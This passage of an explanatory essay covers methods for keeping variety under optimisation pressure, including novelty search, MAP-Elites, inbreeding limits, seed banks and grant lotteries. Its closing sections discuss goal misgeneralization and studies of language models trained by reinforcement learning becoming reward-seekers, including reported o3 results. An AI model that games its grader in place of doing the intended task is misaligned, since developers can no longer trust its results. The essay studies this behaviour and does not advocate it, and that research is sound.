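Their best-known test used a simulated robot in a maze. The obvious proxy for progress was how close the robot finished to the exit. The hard maze had dead ends near the exit, and the route to the exit first led away from it, so selection on distance filled the population with robots stuck behind the same wall. Novelty search scored each robot by how far it finished from where other robots had finished. Once many robots had reached a dead end, finishing there again scored low, so selection favoured robots that finished somewhere new. Selection on distance solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, random selection in 4, and novelty search in 39.

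Novelty search doesn't measure quality, so a slow, clumsy route through new territory scores as well as a good one. *MAP-Elites*, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, adds a measure of quality. The user chooses some features that describe a solution and divides their possible values into cells. The program repeatedly takes a stored solution, alters it at random, and works out which cell the result belongs in. If the cell is empty, the program stores the new solution there. Otherwise, it replaces the current solution only if the new one is better. A dealer using this method would keep the best van salesperson, the best sports-car salesperson and so on, without making them compete with each other.

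Antoine Cully, Mouret, Clune and Danesh Tarapore used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for injuries that nobody had specified. They classified gaits by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, with five levels for each of six legs, which gave 15,625 cells. The program filled about 13,000 of them with different gaits. When the researchers broke or removed a leg, the robot tried a few promising gaits from the stored set, used each result to revise its estimates for similar gaits, and usually found a working one in under two minutes. This is unusually direct evidence for the third premise, because some of the gaits that worked after the damage were inferior for a healthy robot, and ordinary selection would have discarded them.

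The price was about 40 million simulated trials before the robot took a step. The number of cells also multiplies with every feature: a seventh leg would have raised it to 78,125. (Controlling entropy or balancing strategies, as some developers of language models do, also rewards difference, but without naming the features in advance.)

### Capping the loss

Breeders cannot afford to keep the best animal of every conceivable kind. *Optimum contribution selection*, which the geneticist Theo Meuwissen set out in 1997, instead sets a limit on how fast inbreeding may rise and seeks the most gain within that limit. If animal i is to supply a share cᵢ of the next generation and has merit gᵢ, the breeder maximises

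Σ cᵢgᵢ subject to Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼaᵢⱼ ≤ K

where aᵢⱼ is how closely animals i and j are related, and K is the limit.

Suppose a breeder has three bulls. A and B are full brothers with merits of 10 and 9.8, and C is unrelated to them and has a merit of 9. The relationship is 1 for a bull with himself, 0.5 between the brothers and 0 between C and either brother. Using A and B equally gives an average merit of 9.9, but the double sum is 0.75, which is over the limit if K is 0.5. Using A and C equally meets the limit, but the average falls to 9.5. The optimum is to breed 46 per cent of the calves from A, 31 per cent from B and 23 per cent from C, which meets the same limit with an average of 9.7.

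Some of the genetic gain that seems to be lost by preserving variation is actually lost through crude selection. In Meuwissen's simulations, selecting under a limit on inbreeding produced 21 to 60 per cent more gain than ordinary selection on estimated merit at the same rate of inbreeding. A limit of this kind may explain the dip in inbreeding among Dutch and Flemish bulls around 2000. Competition still discourages companies from observing such a limit, because a company that does so sells slightly worse semen this year than a rival that ignores it, while the benefit goes to the whole breed.

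*PRICE-RL* applies the idea of a controlled rate to protein design by reinforcement learning. It uses the Price equation to split each training update into a part that makes existing variants more common and a part that explores new ones, and a controller keeps the balance between them near a target. In tests on 149,361 variants of one protein, it beat a rival method by 12.4 per cent after 8,000 queries and found 2.5 times as many distinct variants in the top 1 per cent at matched fitness.

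### Keeping reserves outside the competition

A seed bank preserves variants however badly they score on the proxy being optimised. In the 1970s a virus called grassy stunt was destroying rice in Asia. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines tested more than 6,000 samples from its collection and found useful resistance in only one, a wild rice from India. No farmer would have grown that plant for its grain, but breeders crossed it with cultivated rice and released resistant varieties within a few years.

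Seed banks can also fail, so they keep copies with each other. When Syria's civil war cut off access to a collection near Aleppo, its managers withdrew duplicates from the vault on Svalbard in 2015, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later returned fresh seed to the vault.

Storage costs little compared with losing a crop, but it doesn't preserve everything. Seeds die, so staff have to regrow them every few decades, and each regrowing from a small sample loses some variants by chance. A stored variety also stops adapting while diseases go on evolving. Moving one gene from a weedy plant into a crop that farmers will buy may take ten years of crossing. The seed companies recovered quickly in 1971 because their reserve was nearly identical to the product. Reserves work well for seeds, frozen semen and copies of software, but badly for anything that has to stay in use to survive, such as the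 skill of reading a scan.

### Limiting contact

People who can see each other's work tend to copy the best of it, which raises the average result but reduces the variety of attempts. Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer tested a compromise in 2018. They asked people in groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of cities over many rounds. Some never saw their partners' routes, some saw them after every round, and some saw them only occasionally.

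The people who worked alone produced the widest range of routes, including many of the best and worst. Constant contact raised the average but made groups less likely to find the best route. Groups with occasional contact got nearly the same average as those in constant contact and found the best route about as often as people who worked alone. They were also the only groups whose strongest members learned from the weaker ones, presumably because the weaker ones had had time to try something else.

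*Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* builds on this experiment to recommend periods of separation in many other systems, including AI. That is a large extrapolation from small groups working on a puzzle where anyone can check which of two routes is shorter. Rosenstock and colleagues found that separation can also slow learning among researchers.

### Several proxies, or a lottery

A variant that scores badly on one measure may score well on another, so using several measures can preserve more kinds of variant. It can also expose variants that exploit a flaw in one measure. The gain depends on how much the measures' errors differ. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports an earlier finding by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues that combining several reward models reduces the exploitation of their flaws but does not eliminate it. They saw more benefit when the models differed from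 the start of pretraining than when they differed only in the last stage of training. Even then, all the models gave high scores to some of the same bad answers.

Under a *funding lottery*, reviewers discard the weak proposals, in some versions fund the few outstanding ones directly, and draw lots among the rest. This is close to quantilisation, and applicants cannot tailor their proposals to win the draw. It gives up less quality than one might expect, because reviewers are poor at ranking similar proposals. Nicholas Graves and colleagues resampled the scores that Australian panels had given to medical proposals and found that 9 per cent of the proposals would always have won funding, 61 per cent never, and 29 per cent only sometimes, depending on who was on the panel.

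New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots for its Explorer Grants since 2013. In a survey of applicants, 63 per cent accepted a lottery for these grants, but only 40 per cent wanted one for other kinds of grant. They also said the lottery had not reduced the time they spent on applications, since they still had to get past the reviewers. The British Academy began drawing lots for small grants in 2022 and reported more applications and a wider spread of winners by ethnic background and institution, though this compares one period with another, and the publicity may have attracted new applicants. None of these results measures whether the research itself became more varied. The closest thing to evidence is a model in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, in which a lottery slowed the spread of careless methods, provided that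 proposals had to pass a test of rigour to enter.

A lottery is neutral towards rare approaches, so it may not preserve them. If 2 of 100 eligible proposals take an unusual approach and the funder draws 20, there is a 64 per cent chance that neither is funded. Repeated small draws lose rare approaches in the same way that genetic drift loses rare gene variants.

### When variety becomes the target

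The main objection to these methods is that a measure of variety is another proxy. It counts some differences that don't matter, and strong optimisation will produce those differences. If the car dealer pays a bonus for an unusual sales style, a salesperson can earn it by wearing a cowboy hat without changing how they sell.

Novelty search is the most exposed because it rewards only difference. Lehman and Stanley showed this by removing part of a maze's outer wall. The robots could then earn novelty endlessly by wandering across the empty plain outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly more than the 2 of 100 for selection on distance. Yuri Burda and colleagues found a similar weakness in programs rewarded for seeing things they failed to predict. A television showing random pictures kept such a program from exploring its maze, because random pictures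 never become predictable.

In MAP-Elites, a worthless variant can occupy an empty cell by differing in some trivial way, but it cannot push a good solution out of another cell. The larger risk is that nobody thinks to include a feature that matters. For example, if the dealer's cells are types of vehicle, the only Portuguese speaker on the staff is no better protected than before.

Optimum contribution selection can lose variation even when nobody is trying to cheat. It seems safer because ancestry cannot be faked, but it can still favour animals that share more DNA than their pedigrees suggest. Anna Sonesson, John Woolliams and Meuwissen simulated breeders who chose animals by their DNA but limited inbreeding by pedigree. The selected animals were distant relatives by pedigree but carried the same favoured stretches of chromosome, so variation around those stretches fell faster than the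 limit implied. Measuring relatedness from DNA as well closed most of the gap.

The number of samples is a tempting measure of a seed bank. The FAO estimated in 2010 that the world's seed banks held about 7.4 million samples, of which fewer than 30 per cent were distinct. Some duplication is a sensible precaution, as the Aleppo collection showed, but a manager judged on the total has no reason to prefer a new wild relative to another sample of a familiar wheat.

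Quantilisation, separation and lotteries withstand the objection best because they do not score variety. Applicants can improve their chances in a lottery only by submitting several versions of one proposal, and a funder can prevent that by limiting each applicant to one submission. The drawback of not scoring variety is that these methods do nothing to find the useful kind. For example, people working separately may all have the same idea.

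A measure of variation is harder to game if it counts variants as different only when they fail for different reasons. Ten wheat varieties that die of the same fungus would then count as one backup, even if their grain differed in colour, and nine language models that miss mostly the same errors would count as about two. But breeders can only test against diseases that already exist, so they also have to keep some varieties without knowing what they might be needed for.

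### Variety of tasks is something else

So far variety has meant different solutions to a problem, but developers of AI systems often use the word to mean training one system on many different tasks. Training on more tasks can reduce the variety of solutions, because a single strategy that works on every task may replace the separate strategies that suited each one.

Training on varied tasks can help an agent learn to tell the reward from things that merely occur alongside it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that learned the wrong goal from uniform training. In one game, the coin was always at the far end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it.

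But every task has a grader, so training on many different tasks can still reinforce *reward-seeking*, the habit of working out what will score well and doing it. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training updates. With one task, a trick specific to that task can be reinforced 1,000 times. With 100 tasks, each specific trick gets about 10 updates, while a habit that works everywhere can still be reinforced 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of this, in which skills and habits learned on one task partly carry over to others. In the model, if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skill, it takes over once there are enough different tasks. The rarer it was at the start, the more tasks it needs.

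The model leaves out a good deal. For instance, it assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not help a reward-seeker with the same task. Arithmetic also transfers between tasks, as reward-seeking does, and varied training would probably strengthen both.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, 3 December 2026) makes the argument more general. Its framework, *trait selection decomposition*, measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward. Adding new tasks to keep a model learning, which seems to have worked well for Beam, may therefore also favour a single motive behind all the answers.

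It is unsettled how often this happens in real models. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, were more inclined to do what they predicted their grader would reward. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Both studies compared versions of a model with different amounts of training. Testing the prediction about variety would require training copies of one model with the same computing budget, some on ten tasks and others on a thousand, for example, and comparing how strongly they favour what they predict the grader will reward.
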